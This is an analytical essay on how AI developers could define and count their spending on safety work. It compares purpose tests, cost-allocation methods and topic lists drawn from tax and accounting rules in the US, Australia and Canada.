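The conditions are meant to prevent abuse. Renting a computer can earn the credit but buying one normally does not, so without them a company could move its own machine to another site, have another firm own it on paper, and rent it back. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI’s Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* (2026), a column by the law professor Andrew Leahey, accepts this rationale but argues that the primary-user condition now disqualifies genuine rentals too.

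Suppose a developer reserves 10,000 chips in a cloud provider's data centre for six months, to keep its work secure and guarantee capacity. The provider owns and runs the chips, but the developer could lose the credit because it is their only user. It might keep the credit if it ran the same experiments on machines shared with other customers. The result also depends on what counts as the computer, which the rule does not define, because the developer might be the primary user of the chips but use only a tenth of the data centre.

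Leahey proposes that the Treasury should presume a rental is genuine if the provider owns, operates and maintains the equipment, keeps it off the customer's premises and bears the risks of ownership. The IRS could still reject a claim if, for example, the customer would bear the loss if the chips fell in value. This seems better than the current rule because it depends on who really owns the equipment. It is less clear that Congress's original reason for helping with computer costs applies to OpenAI, which is not a small business, although Congress did not write a size limit into the law.

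For a safety spending claim, it does not matter who owns the chips, because an experiment is equally useful on rented or owned ones. But a developer that owns its chips could overstate its spending, because it decides what price to put on its safety team's use of them. If an hour of computing costs the developer $2 and it records the hour at the $6 it would charge a customer, its reported safety spending on compute triples without any extra safety work. Developers should probably report compute at cost, along with the number of chip-hours.

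### A version of the test for safety research

Under this approach, a developer would describe each project by the open safety question, the alternatives people tried and how they judged the results. For example, researchers might not know whether a monitor that examines a model's internal activity can detect lies that a monitor reading only the model's answers would miss. They build both monitors and a third that combines them, then test all three on the same 1,000 conversations, half of which contain a known lie. They compare how many lies each monitor catches when set to wrongly flag 1% of the honest conversations.

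This is much more informative than "monitoring research, $3 million". An outside expert could judge whether the answer was already known, whether the alternatives were serious and whether the comparison was fair. The project would count even if none of the monitors worked, so developers would have no reason to hide failures.

The test is also stricter than the OECD's criteria when a developer calls its programming project safety research. The developer would have to show that its researchers set out to learn whether the new training method reduced dangerous mistakes, and that they measured those mistakes. If they compared the training methods only by the length of the tasks the model could complete, the results would show that they were studying something other than dangerous mistakes.

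A developer could get around this by adding a cheap safety measurement to every capabilities experiment. Suppose it spends $10 million comparing two training methods and another $50,000 checking which resulting model is more willing to help with a cyberattack. The check might count as safety research, but counting the other $10 million would be hard to justify unless the safety question was a reason for doing the training. The test cannot fully settle cases where researchers needed the same training run to answer both the safety question and the capabilities question.

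Its bigger weakness, which it shares with the OECD's criteria, is that it leaves out valuable routine work. Suppose one developer spends $20 million running a monitor known to be effective, while a second spends $20 million testing five new monitors, none of which works. The first has probably prevented more harm so far, but only the second has any safety research to report. If people judged developers only by their reported spending on safety research, a developer might look worse for switching from experiments to a method that works.

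Excluding routine work is much less of a problem for a tax credit than for a definition of AI safety work, because companies can earn money from a successful product without the government's help. A developer may earn nothing extra from running a good monitor, so recognition for routine safety work could matter more.

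## Counting work by its main purpose

A test based on purpose can include routine work that a test for research leaves out. If a developer runs a monitor to stop criminals from misusing its model, the cost of running it counts, as does the cost of an experiment on a better monitor, because both are meant to prevent misuse.

The case for this approach is strongest when two projects use the same methods. Suppose two teams each spend $1 million training a model to find security holes in software. One wants to learn how much damage criminals could do with such a model, and the other wants to improve a coding product. They might use the same data, chips and code, and be equally unsure of the result. An inspector could not tell which project was safety work without knowing why each team was doing it. Purpose also affects what the teams do next, because the first can stop once it understands the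 danger, while the second will want to keep improving the model.

The definition of safety work already refers to its aim, and the OECD likewise describes a research project as organised and managed "for a specific purpose". Counting work by its main purpose is difficult because people often have several purposes and may misreport them.

### Research budgets by objective

The OECD asks governments to divide their research budgets among 14 objectives, including health, energy, the environment and defence. One of its examples is a project to develop fuel cells for military equipment in remote, hostile places. The engineers are working on an energy problem, but the money counts as defence spending because the defence ministry is paying for a military capability.

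A programme with several objectives is classified under its primary one. A government might pay for a new aircraft mainly for military reasons, but also to increase exports and help civil aviation. It can record all three aims in its own database, but it reports the aircraft to the OECD as defence research. Countries may also record a secondary objective for each item. The OECD warns that this can make comparisons between objectives misleading, presumably because readers may count the same money twice.

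The defence category covers research for military purposes, and may include basic, nuclear and space research that a defence ministry finances. But if the ministry pays for civil research on health or the weather, that money goes under the civil objective. When counting its safety work, an AI developer could likewise leave out product work that its safety department funds and include safety work that a product department funds.

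The OECD takes the objective of research from the funder's budget because researchers are less likely to know why the government paid for it. It also has categories for general university funding and for other research with no particular objective. AI developers would need a similar category for general research, such as work on a theory of how neural networks learn, so that they did not have to call it either safety or capabilities work.

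Counting work by its main purpose suits statistics fairly well, since every sum must be assigned to a category and a government usually gains little by choosing one civil category over another. An AI developer has more reason to prefer that its work be counted as safety.

### Australia's dominant-purpose test

Australia gives companies tax relief for "core" research, which means experiments whose outcome nobody can know in advance, and for supporting activities directly related to it. Under section 355-30 of the Income Tax Assessment Act 1997, some supporting activities count only if the company undertakes them "for the dominant purpose of supporting core R&D activities". This stricter test applies to work that produces goods or services, or directly relates to producing them, and to work that cannot be core research, such as market surveys and legal compliance. An early draft from the Australian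 Treasury contrasted this purpose with "a broader commercial or other purpose".

The department that runs the scheme says in its draft *Guide to Interpretation* that a company applying the test should compare the strength of all its purposes and consider whether it would have done the work without the research. A consumer survey can qualify if the company mainly wants the answers to help design an experiment, but not if it mainly wants them to plan its marketing.

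A commercial aim does not automatically disqualify an activity, according to PwC's *“Dominant Purpose” test in the R&D Tax Incentive*. But an activity does not qualify just because the research could not happen without it. For instance, an experiment may depend on material from a factory's normal production, even though the company does not run the factory for the experiment.

The tax consultancy Swanson Reed describes a case under an earlier law in which a tribunal refused a company's claim for a trial at an oil refinery. The tribunal accepted that the first three days were systematic and experimental, but found that the company had carried out the trial for production and that the work involved no innovation or technical risk.

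The dispute over Moreton Resources was harder. The company built a pilot plant in Queensland to test whether it could turn coal into gas underground. The plant failed in March 2010 and contaminated the groundwater, and the state government ordered the company to shut it down. Moreton later claimed tax relief for monitoring and cleaning up the site from 2012 to 2014.

The department argued that the dominant purpose of this work was to obey the state's orders. The tribunal disagreed in 2022, as the department explains in *AAT Decision – Moreton Resources Ltd*. One aim of the original research was to find out whether the plant could operate without harming the environment, and the tribunal found that the only purpose of the later monitoring and clean-up was to support that research. All but three of the disputed activities qualified, according to Swanson Reed's *Updated AAT Decision* (2022).

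It is a little surprising that a government-ordered clean-up had no other purpose, but the ruling shows that a legal obligation need not be the main reason for doing something. Moreton had no commercial operation at the plant, though, so its purpose was easier to identify than that of an AI developer with a model on sale. The case was also slow. The tribunal first ruled against Moreton in 2018, the Federal Court set that decision aside in 2019, and the final ruling came eight years after the last of the work.

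### Sole, dominant and substantial purposes

Australia applies a looser purpose test to core research. Generating new knowledge only has to be a substantial purpose, so a company can have other reasons that matter just as much. The department's *AAT decision – JLSP* summarises a 2016 case in which the regulator argued that a company's purpose was to fulfil a contract. The tribunal found that the company also intended to learn how well a drug worked, and accepted its clinical trials as core research.

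Australia has adopted a much stricter test for tobacco and gambling companies. They can no longer get research tax relief for work related to tobacco or gambling unless they do it "for the sole purpose of harm minimisation", according to Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 56, 2025-26* (2026). The law received Royal Assent in June 2026 and applies from July 2025, according to KPMG's *Australia* (2026). The Treasury explained in *Exposure draft legislation* (2025) that taxpayers should not subsidise research that can worsen addiction and other harms.

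This is one of the closest parallels to safety work, because the government supports companies that sell a risky product only when they try to make it less harmful. But a sole-purpose test would probably exclude too much AI work. A betting company that studied how to identify addicted customers could lose its tax relief if it also wanted to use the results in marketing. Similarly, an AI developer could not count a method that made its models safer if it also hoped the method would please customers.

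The choice of threshold can greatly change the total. Suppose a developer has four $10 million projects, and safety makes up 100%, 70%, 50% and 30% of the reasons for doing them. A sole-purpose test would count $10 million and a dominant-purpose test $20 million. A substantial-purpose test would count $40 million if 30% is enough to be substantial. People rarely know their reasons this precisely, so most disputes would be about the middle projects.

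Australia may soon stop using the dominant-purpose test for supporting activities. In May 2026 the government announced that it would remove these activities from the scheme from July 2028 and give more relief for core research (ATO 2026, *Tax Reform*). Supporting activities make up just under a third of current claims (Sinclair 2026, *RDTI or not RDTI*). In late November the Senate sent the bill to an inquiry (Tse 2026, *Innovative business and R&D tax incentives bill pushed back for inquiry*).

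An earlier government-commissioned review, *Ambitious Australia* (2026), proposed a fixed allowance based on a company's core research spending, partly because companies found it unclear which supporting activities qualified. The government's plan is weaker evidence against the test, since the government also wants to limit the scheme's cost. A fixed allowance might be useful for safety research. With a 20% allowance, a developer with $50 million of qualifying experiments would report $60 million, and nobody would have to work out why it had cleaned each dataset.

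### The US orphan drug credit

The United States has a separate tax credit for testing drugs for rare diseases. Congress created it in the Orphan Drug Act of 1983 because companies were neglecting diseases with too few patients to make a drug profitable. A disease counts as rare if it affects fewer than 200,000 people in the country. A more common disease can also qualify if the company cannot reasonably expect to recover its costs from US sales.

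The company must first ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, to designate the drug for a particular rare disease. It can then claim a credit for 25% of the qualifying cost of human trials for that disease, down from 50% before 2018. The credit covers only trials between the designation and the drug's approval. For seven years after approving an orphan drug, the FDA usually will not approve a competitor's version of the drug for that disease.

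This largely avoids the need to investigate motives. A company that cares only about profit can still earn the credit if it tests the drug for the designated disease. Designation in advance also stops the company from relabeling old trials as rare-disease research.

But companies can still choose how to describe a disease. Critics accuse them of "salami slicing", or dividing a common disease into narrow uses that each have fewer than 200,000 patients. *Drugmakers Manipulate Orphan Drug Rules To Create Prized Monopolies*, a Kaiser Health News investigation (Tribble and Lupkin, 2017), found that about 450 drugs had won orphan approval since 1983. More than 70 of them were already on the mass market, and more than 80 others had approval for more than one rare disease. Together, these two groups made up about a third of the total.

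One of the 70 was Humira, which the FDA first approved in 2002 for rheumatoid arthritis, a disease that more than a million Americans have. Its maker later won orphan status for the drug as a treatment for the childhood form, which the company said affected 30,000 to 50,000 people.

Defenders of the system reply that these drugs still help patients. Children may need different doses from adults or have different side effects, and without a trial their doctors would have to guess. Some narrow uses also reflect real biological differences, especially in cancer. These are good reasons to think the trials have value, but they don't show that companies needed the credit to run them. The figures are also inconclusive, because they include drugs that companies tested for separate rare diseases, which is not slicing.

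The FDA grants a drug orphan status for only some patients with a common disease if some property of the drug, such as its toxicity, makes it unsuitable for the rest. For example, a cancer drug might be so toxic that only people who have run out of other treatments should take it. A company could not get the status for only patients in their thirties if the drug would suit older patients equally well. In 2018 the FDA also generally stopped granting orphan status for the childhood form of a disease that is common in adults.

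A similar rule would be useful for AI. Suppose a developer trains a model to reason better and describes the project as "improving reasoning about dangerous requests". If the training improves the model's reasoning about everything else just as much, that description is arbitrarily narrow, and the developer should not use it to count the whole project as safety work.

### Whose purpose counts

The OECD classifies research budgets by the funder's purpose. In Australia, according to Swanson Reed, the purpose must be that of the company claiming the tax relief, even if it is doing the work under contract for someone else. AI developers would also have to decide whose purpose counts within the same company.

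Suppose a researcher builds a lie detector because she fears that future models will deceive people. Her manager funds it because customers complain about false answers, and the chief executive approves it because a reputation for safety helps the company raise money. If work were classified by the researcher's purpose, a developer could increase its safety total by hiring worried people to work on ordinary products. If it were classified by the company's ultimate purpose, almost nothing would count, since most companies ultimately want to make money. The purpose of the budget holder, in this case the manager, is probably the best choice, because that person decides whether the work goes ahead and usually has to compare it with other uses of the same staff or compute.

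Purposes can also change. Under the Australian guide, companies are to assess their purpose when an activity starts, and a company that discovers something by accident cannot later claim that it was doing research. The FDA does not withdraw a drug's orphan status just because the disease later becomes common. AI developers could similarly leave old figures unchanged when a project's purpose changes. If a developer spends $6 million building a tool to detect deception and then $4 million turning it into a product, it should count only the $6 million as safety work.

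The Australian guide allows only one dominant purpose, so an activity with two equally strong purposes presumably has none. When the purposes are nearly equal, a small disagreement can change the total a lot. If one reviewer thinks safety was slightly the stronger reason for a $100 million training run, and another thinks it was slightly the weaker, their totals differ by $100 million. Dividing the cost between the two purposes would avoid this jump, but someone would have to choose the shares.

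A developer might also combine projects to report more safety spending. Suppose it has a $60 million project mainly for safety and a $40 million project mainly for its products. If it calls them a single programme, it can argue that the programme is mainly for safety and count all $100 million.

### A main-purpose test for safety work

A developer could use the following wording:

1. Work counts as safety work if the person who approved its budget did so mainly to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm.
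2. Safety is the main aim if the budget holder would otherwise have cut the budget by more than half.
3. The developer states the aim before the work starts. If the aim changes, the classification changes from that date.
4. The developer applies the test to the smallest piece of work with its own budget.
5. Work that a law requires can count if the law's main aim is to prevent serious harm from AI.
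6. If the budget holder cannot say which aim is stronger, the developer reports the work separately as mixed-purpose.

The second rule makes "main" less vague by considering how much would have been spent without the safety aim. If a manager would have spent only $3 million on a $10 million project without that aim, all $10 million counts, but if she would have spent $8 million anyway, none of it does. Programming research that a developer labels as safety work would usually fail this test, since the developer would have paid for it anyway.

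Without the fifth rule, a developer's safety total could fall even though it was still running the same tests. If a government made tests for dangerous capabilities compulsory, the developer might say that it now ran them mainly to obey the law, and they would no longer count as safety work.

The most serious problem is that outsiders cannot see what a manager would have done without the safety aim. If safety projects get chips more quickly, managers will learn to mention safety in their requests. Stating the aim in advance makes it harder to invent one later but does not prove that the aim was sincere.

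The second rule can also exclude safety work because it is profitable. Suppose a developer spends $20 million a year making its models harder for criminals to hijack, mainly because it fears serious harm. Banks then start paying so much for secure models that the developer would do the same work for the money alone. Its safety total falls by $20 million, although the work and its benefits have not changed. This is reasonable if the total is meant to show how much the developer gives up for safety, but misleading if it is meant to show how much protection the developer provides.

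## Dividing the cost of mixed projects

An alternative to a main-purpose test is to divide a project's cost, so that a $10 million project that is 40% about safety adds $4 million to the safety total instead of nothing. A developer then gains much less by persuading someone that safety was narrowly the main purpose.

Nobody can directly observe what share of a mixed project counts as R&D, so statisticians and tax authorities estimate it from something they can measure, such as hours worked or the extra materials an experiment needed. The choice of measure can make the estimate several times larger or smaller.

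### Shares of staff time

The OECD counts research staff in full-time equivalents. It divides the hours a person actually spent on research during a year by the hours conventionally worked in a year. An employee who spends 30% of a full-time year on research counts as 0.3. Someone who works 40% of normal hours for half the year, and spends 60% of that time on research, counts as 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.12.

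The full-time equivalent method exists because research is the main job of some people and a secondary part of the job for others. Suppose an AI developer has 10 full-time safety researchers and 40 product engineers who each spend a fifth of their time on safety. Counting only the specialists gives 10 people and counting everyone involved gives 50, but the full-time equivalent is 18.

The OECD limits the staff time that organisations can count as R&D. Nobody can count as more than one full-time equivalent in a year, and statisticians should check whether anyone below 0.1 of a full-time equivalent, or about 20 working days, contributes enough to include. An accountant who works only for one research team counts as research staff, but the company's general accounting branch does not. Similar limits would stop an AI developer from adding 2% of every manager's year to its safety total.

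The formula would need to divide by the hours people actually worked, not by the hours in a normal week. If a researcher works 60 hours a week, half on safety and half on capabilities, and the normal week is 40 hours, her safety share is 30/40, or 0.75, and so is her capabilities share. A developer that published only the safety share would make its staff look much more committed to safety than they were.

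Dividing costs by time spent works well when people do different things at different times. It is less useful for an engineer who spends the whole week on a training method that makes a model both safer and more useful. If she writes "50% safety" on her time sheet, she is only giving her opinion of the project's purpose as a number.

Staff time is also a poor guide to how much compute spending goes to safety. A developer might spend $100 million on staff and $900 million on compute, with safety work taking up 20% of staff time but only 5% of compute. If it applies the staff share to everything, it reports $200 million of safety spending. If it allocates staff costs by staff time and compute costs by compute use, it reports $65 million, made up of $20 million for staff and $45 million for compute. The second method is clearly better, and a developer that already records who uses its chips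 could adopt it at little expense.

### The 80% threshold

Under the US research credit, if at least 80% of the research activities on a product belong to a process of experimentation, all of them qualify. A company therefore does not have to separate every hour of experiment from the work around it. Brennan (2023), in *Little Sandy Coal Co. Inc. v. Commissioner*, an appeal court judgment about a shipbuilder, explains how to calculate that share. The denominator is all the research activities on the product, meaning investigative work that the tax code accepts as research and does not exclude. The numerator is the part of those activities that belongs to a process of experimentation.

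For example, a company spends $1 million on research activities for a new electric bicycle. If $850,000 of this goes toward a process of experimentation, the share is 85% and the whole $1 million qualifies. If only $790,000 does, the share is 79% and the bicycle does not qualify.

The company can then use the shrink-back rule, which applies the test again to the most significant part of the product, and then to smaller parts, until a part passes or no part can be divided further. Suppose the company spent $500,000 of the $1 million on the motor and $500,000 on the frame, and that $450,000 of the motor spending and $340,000 of the frame spending was experimental. The motor passes at 90%, so its $500,000 qualifies. The frame fails at 68%, so the company has to test smaller parts of it, such as the folding joint.

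This threshold is a sensible compromise between precision and paperwork. Researchers inevitably spend some time on calls to suppliers and other inquiries that are not quite experiments, and removing every such hour from an almost entirely experimental project would waste effort. But falling just below the threshold can sharply reduce the qualifying amount. In the bicycle example, a fall from 85% to 79% halves it, at least until the company finds a part of the frame that passes.

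The exact threshold is a matter of convention. The Canada Revenue Agency's *SR&ED Glossary* defines "all or substantially all" as 90% or more, while the US regulation sets "substantially all" at 80%.

A company can influence the result by combining projects, as it can with a main-purpose test. If it spends $10 million on a component that is 95% experimental and $10 million on another that is 70% experimental, only the first passes on its own. Together they reach 82.5%, so all $20 million qualifies. The US rule tests the whole product first, so a component that would fail on its own can qualify as part of the product.

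The regulation allows companies to measure activities by cost or on another reasonable basis that they apply consistently, and the choice can change the result. In a project with 750 hours of experiments at $120 an hour and 250 hours of other research at $80, experiments make up 75% of the hours but 82% of the cost, so the project passes only if measured by cost. The consistency requirement stops a company from switching between the two measures, but not from choosing the more favourable one at the start.

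### New ships and old activities

The shipbuilder in *Little Sandy Coal* claimed the credit for 11 vessels of kinds it had never built before. The court examined two of them, a tanker barge and a dry dock, which is a vessel that partly submerges and then lifts a ship out of the water for repairs. A technician estimated that 87% of the production workers' time on the tanker went into items that differed from those on an earlier tanker. The company argued that substantially all of the work on each vessel was experimental because most of the vessel was new.

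Brennan rejected this because the 80% rule applies to activities, not to the physical parts of a product. A welder may spend weeks on a new section of hull whose design is already settled, while engineers may spend months experimenting on one valve in a ship that is otherwise identical to the last one. Brennan criticised an earlier court decision for accepting a claim for an innovative military craft largely because the craft was new.

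The point applies even more strongly to AI. When a developer trains a model from scratch, all of the model's parameters are new. If newness measured research, every such training run would count as entirely research, even one that followed a well-tested method. Newness would be an even worse measure of how much of the work was for safety.

The lower court had tried to calculate the share of the tanker's wages that went on experiments. It generously assumed that all $609,276 in wages for designers, managers and other non-production staff on the 11 vessels went on experiments for the tanker alone. Adding the tanker's production wages of $2,505,491 brought the total to $3,114,767, so the experimental share was 19.6%.

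Brennan agreed that the company should lose but disagreed with part of this method. The lower court had included the cost of building the vessel in the bottom of the fraction while ruling that it could never appear in the top, even if the vessel was a pilot model. The result would then depend on how expensive a model is to build, so a company developing a plastic fork could pass while one that did equally serious experiments on a car failed. Brennan held that building a pilot model can count as part of a process of experimentation if the company uses the model to test alternatives scientifically.

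An AI developer would face the same problem. If it spent $2 million analysing a model that cost $200,000 to train, the analysis would be 91% of the total cost. If the model cost $50 million, the same analysis would be less than 4%. A safety team that needs to study large models should not fail a test based on this share just because large models are expensive.

The shipbuilder lost because it could not show how much of its staff's work was experimental. It had also claimed the credit for whole vessels, so the court could not apply the shrink-back rule to parts that the company's engineers had repeatedly redesigned, such as the tanker's towing bridle. Miller Canfield's *Seventh Circuit Decision Complicates Documentation of Research Activities for Tax Credit Purposes* (2023), a law firm's commentary, says that the ruling creates confusion about how to document research and arguably undermines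 the purpose of the credit. Keeping separate accounts for each component may be a burden for a small shipyard, but it should be easier for an AI developer, whose computers can log most of the relevant costs automatically.

### Incremental cost

Another method counts only incremental cost, meaning cost that the company would not have incurred without the research. The leading US decision on this, *Union Carbide Corp. et al. v. Comm* (Korman, 2012), concerns experiments that a chemical company ran while making products for sale.

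Union Carbide ran the experiments at two plants in Louisiana in 1994 and 1995. In one project, it treated its furnace coils with a compound meant to prevent coke, a byproduct that damages the equipment. The treatment did not work, but the furnaces still produced the normal amount of ethylene. In another, it tried a different catalyst in 19 production runs, but this caused operating problems and produced too much low-grade plastic.

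Both projects qualified as research. The dispute was about raw materials that Union Carbide would have bought anyway and that ended up in products it sold. According to Mondaq's *US Tax Court Provides Further Guidance on Research Credit Claims*, the company claimed a share of the plant's raw materials based on how long the experimental runs lasted. If those runs took up a tenth of the year, for instance, it would claim a tenth of the year's materials. That share reflects how long research and production went on together, not how much the research added to the company's spending.

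Korman allowed only the additional supplies, because the credit was meant to overcome companies' reluctance to pay for research. Paying them for materials they would have used anyway would be an "unintended windfall". If a run used $10 million of ordinary raw materials and $200,000 of extra chemicals for the experiment, only the $200,000 would count.

There is a reasonable case against the incremental rule. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Union Carbide Co. v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* points out that Union Carbide had to operate its processes for long periods to test the improvements, so the experiments could not have happened without the raw materials. The rule can also penalise companies for avoiding waste. A company that built a separate test plant and threw away the output might be able to claim all of its materials, while one that learned the same thing during normal production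 could claim very little.

A tax adviser quoted in International Tax Review's *Manufacturers hit by US ruling in Union Carbide R&D case* thought the company had asked for too much instead of making a good-faith effort to separate the research supplies from the production costs. But Rosemary Pooler, one of the judges who ruled against Union Carbide, wrote that Congress "may well have intended" to include such supplies and had failed to make this clear.

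The legal basis for the decision is now weaker. In a brief in *J.G. Boswell*, the National Association of Manufacturers (2026) and a chemical industry group argue that the law covers "any amount" a company spends on supplies used in research, even if it would have bought them anyway. They add that Korman deferred to the IRS's interpretation of an ambiguous regulation, and that the Supreme Court has since sharply limited such deference. However, KPMG's *U.S. Tax Court* (2026) reports that the Tax Court rejected a similar challenge to another research-credit regulation in June 2026. The argument about windfalls, which is the part that matters for safety spending claims, does not depend on deference to the IRS.

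### Chickens as pilot models

A more recent case shows how a company can include the full cost of production in a research claim. *Gary C. George and Robin A. George v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (Greaves, 2026) concerned a poultry company that had tested vaccines, probiotics and other treatments on chickens it was raising for sale. The company claimed the cost of the chickens' feed, including $4,748,616 for the 2013 trials of one probiotic, which made no meaningful difference to the birds.

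The IRS argued that the trials were about the process of raising chickens and aimed to produce the same bird more cheaply. Greaves found that the company was trying to develop a better product, a chicken with a healthier gut that needed fewer antibiotics. He therefore treated the experimental birds as pilot models and accepted their feed as a research cost. The company had to raise them to full weight to find out whether the treatment worked.

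The company would presumably have fed its chickens with or without the probiotic, just as Union Carbide would have bought its raw materials anyway. Union Carbide also could not have tested its treatment without running the furnaces. The main difference is that Union Carbide was trying to improve how it made a product, while the poultry company had persuaded the court that it was improving the product itself. Companies therefore have a strong incentive to describe process research as product research.

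### Canada's rule for production runs

Canada has a more systematic way to decide between full and incremental cost. Under the Canada Revenue Agency's *SR&ED During Production Runs Policy* (2012), which the agency revised in 2016, a company that experiments during a production run has to establish whether the run itself was experimental or commercial. (SR&ED is the Canadian name for tax-supported research and development.)

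The run is experimental if the research creates a technical risk to the product or the process. For example, engineers might operate a machine well outside its normal temperature range, knowing they could spoil the batch or damage the equipment. In that case the company can claim the labour and materials for as much production as the experiment requires, but not for any production beyond that. If the run is commercial, the company can claim only the extra costs.

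Selling a batch does not determine whether it was experimental, because a company may sell an experimental batch or fail to sell an ordinary one. The agency looks for signs that people took the risk seriously at the time, such as special operating instructions, approval from senior management, or a smaller batch than usual, though no single sign is decisive.

When nobody can isolate the research in a commercial run, the company may subtract the standard cost of a normal run from the actual cost. If a normal run costs $500,000 and the run with the experiment cost $560,000, the company can claim up to $60,000, as long as the research reasonably accounts for the difference. The agency must agree to this method, and the company must give up its right to appeal. These conditions probably discourage companies from using the method just to avoid keeping proper accounts.

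Incremental cost can be a very small part of the total. When Canada tightened an earlier version of this policy, Pulp and Paper Canada reported that companies in industries that experiment on their production lines were seeing their credits fall by 90% or more. A company that spent $1 million on test runs could previously have received a $200,000 credit, which a 90% cut would reduce to $20,000. A trade magazine has reason to emphasise the losses, but one would expect credits to fall. The figures do not show whether companies gave up useful experiments or only lost a subsidy for ordinary production.

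The cost of a mixed run should be compared with the cost of the same run without the experiment, not with what the company spent in earlier years. The US research credit is meant to reward increases in research by paying only for spending above a base amount, but the Congressional Research Service concludes that this "has not been successful". Under the regular credit, the base must be at least half of current spending. This minimum affects nearly all companies, so an extra dollar of research typically earns them 10 cents instead of 20. Under the simplified version, more research this year raises the base for the next three years, which reduces later credits. The service found the credit no better at targeting additional research than a flat credit would be.

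### A default for costs that nobody can separate

Some costs cannot reasonably be divided, and international accounting rules set a default for them. IAS 38, the standard on intangible assets used in many countries outside the United States, separates an internal project into a research phase and a development phase. Companies deduct research costs from profit immediately. They record development costs as an asset once the project meets six conditions, including technical feasibility, and then usually spread the cost over later years. If a company cannot distinguish the two phases, it must treat all of the spending as research.

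A company might spend $10 million on a project, with $4 million going to research and $6 million to development that meets the conditions. If it can separate the phases, it deducts $4 million from that year's profit and records the other $6 million as an asset. Otherwise it deducts the full $10 million, and its profit for the year is $6 million lower.

This default is easy to apply and gives companies that want to report higher profits a good reason to keep clear accounts. But a company that prefers to deduct everything at once, perhaps to avoid a large write-off if the product fails, may make little effort to separate the phases. It can also affect the result by treating two projects as one.

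An AI equivalent of the IAS 38 default would exclude from the safety total any cost that the developer cannot separate. Under IAS 38, a project's spending counts as research when the company cannot separate research from development, and research is the less attractive category for a company that wants a high profit. Safety is the more attractive category for a developer making a safety spending claim. Treating every indivisible project as safety work would therefore be a mistake, because the developer could increase its total by keeping worse records.

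That would leave out some real safety work. A training method that was equally important for safety and usefulness would add nothing to the total, however much it reduced harm. A developer could reduce this problem by reporting indivisible costs on a separate line. If it spent $30 million on clearly separate safety work and $50 million on work it could not divide, readers would know that the true figure was between $30 million and $80 million. This range is less precise than a single number, but the developer would not have to invent a percentage to produce it.

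### Safety experiments on a commercial training run

A safety experiment on a commercial model is very similar to Union Carbide's experiments. A developer might spend $100 million training a model for sale. During the run, its safety researchers save a copy of the model at 20 points and test each copy for signs of deception, at an incremental cost of $3 million in staff and compute. If the developer claimed $103 million, it would be doing what Union Carbide did, because it would have trained the model anyway.

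The developer could reach other figures without obviously cheating. If the researchers collected their 20 copies during the second half of the run, dividing the training cost by time would assign $50 million of it to safety, in addition to the $3 million. The developer could also follow the poultry company and describe the whole model as a pilot model of a safer product. Developers presumably want every new model to be safer than the last in some respect, so they could make this argument for almost any training run.

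The Canadian distinction helps to identify when more than the extra cost should count. Testing saved copies doesn't put the commercial model at risk. But if the researchers use an untried safety method for the last tenth of training, and it might ruin the model, that part of the run looks experimental, and there is a fair case for counting its $10 million cost. The risk would have to come from the safety method, not from any risky ideas the product team may be trying in the same run.

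An outsider could check whether managers prepared for the experiment to fail. If they approved the risk in writing and set aside money to repeat the last tenth, they probably believed that it could fail. If they were already training a second copy in the usual way and planned to sell that one, the first copy was clearly experimental. If they made no preparations, they may not have thought there was much risk.

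A model that nobody intends to sell is easier to classify. The Canada Revenue Agency's *SR&ED while Developing an Asset Policy* defines a pilot plant as a facility developed primarily for research and used only for its technical or experimental content. A model that a developer trains solely to study deception is a close equivalent, so its full cost should count as safety spending.

This leads to the same unfairness as in manufacturing. Suppose the researchers could have answered their question with a separate model costing $20 million. A developer that did so would report $20 million, while one that used the commercial run would report $3 million for the same knowledge. The second developer would appear to care less about safety because it was more efficient.

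The Shapley value, a compromise from game theory, averages the cost each aim adds when it is counted first and when it is counted second. Safety research would cost $20 million alone and adds $3 million to the commercial run, so its share is $11.5 million. The commercial model would cost $100 million alone and adds $83 million to an existing safety project, so its share is $91.5 million. The two shares add up to the $103 million the developer spent.

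This method is arguably fairer, but it depends on a $20 million estimate for a model that nobody built. A developer that wanted a larger safety total could claim that the separate model would have cost $60 million, which would raise its safety share to $31.5 million. Incremental cost is harder to inflate because the developer can log the chip-hours and staff time for the extra tests.

Even incremental cost requires an estimate of what the project would have cost without the safety work. A factory that makes the same chemical every week knows its standard cost, but a developer rarely trains the same large model twice. The developer could record the planned cost of a training run before the safety team makes any changes, then explain any difference from the actual cost. This would work well for tests on saved copies of the model, which are clearly extra work. It would work less well if the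 safety team removed dangerous biology texts from the training data. The filtering has a cost, but the run might become slightly cheaper because it processes less text, and any loss of useful knowledge in the finished model would not appear in the accounts.

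## Counting work by topic: lists of safety subjects

The simplest way to count safety work is to publish a list of safety subjects, such as alignment, interpretability and resistance to misuse, and count all work on them. An inspector could tell from a one-page summary that a project was about detecting deception. Nobody would have to ask a manager what she would otherwise have funded, or estimate the cost of a model that was never built.

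A developer would also know before starting a project whether it counted. The list could include theoretical work not aimed at a product, and routine work such as running a proven monitor, which tests for research exclude.

### A proposed tax credit for safety research

In March 2025 the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a tax credit based on such a list. Its *AI Security Tax Incentive* would give developers back 25% of their spending on eight subjects: AI governance, security, safety, bias and fairness, alignment, transparency, data privacy, and human-AI collaboration. "Safety" here means only robustness and fail-safe mechanisms.

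To qualify, a developer would have to spend more on these subjects than it did the year before and publish its findings, leaving out details that would create a security risk. It would also need a public policy on how it assesses and manages the risks of its models. The credit would expire after ten years.

The publication rule suits a topic list well because outsiders could read the papers and check their subjects. Checking how much was spent would be harder, since a paper that cost $50,000 may look much like one that cost $5 million.

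The rule on increased spending is less clear. Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives*, the group's explanation of the proposal, gives the example of a fictional developer that spends $40 million on the listed subjects. The 25% rate applies to the whole amount, giving $10 million. A developer that had spent $39 million the year before would then get $10 million for adding $1 million, while one that had already been spending $40 million would get nothing. Haykel also describes the $10 million as income exempt from tax, which would save the developer only $2.1 million at the 21% federal corporate rate, whereas a true credit would save it the full $10 million.

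Haykel calls the choice of subjects "expansive", and some are very broad. Human-AI collaboration, for example, covers research on effective ways for people and AI to interact, which could include most work on a chatbot's interface. The proposal defines fairness research as finding and reducing discriminatory outcomes, but Haykel defines it as ensuring that all users benefit comparably. Improving a chatbot's Portuguese might count under Haykel's definition but probably not under the proposal's. The Treasury and the IRS would have the difficult task of settling the definitions later, and the list would not be quick to apply until they had.

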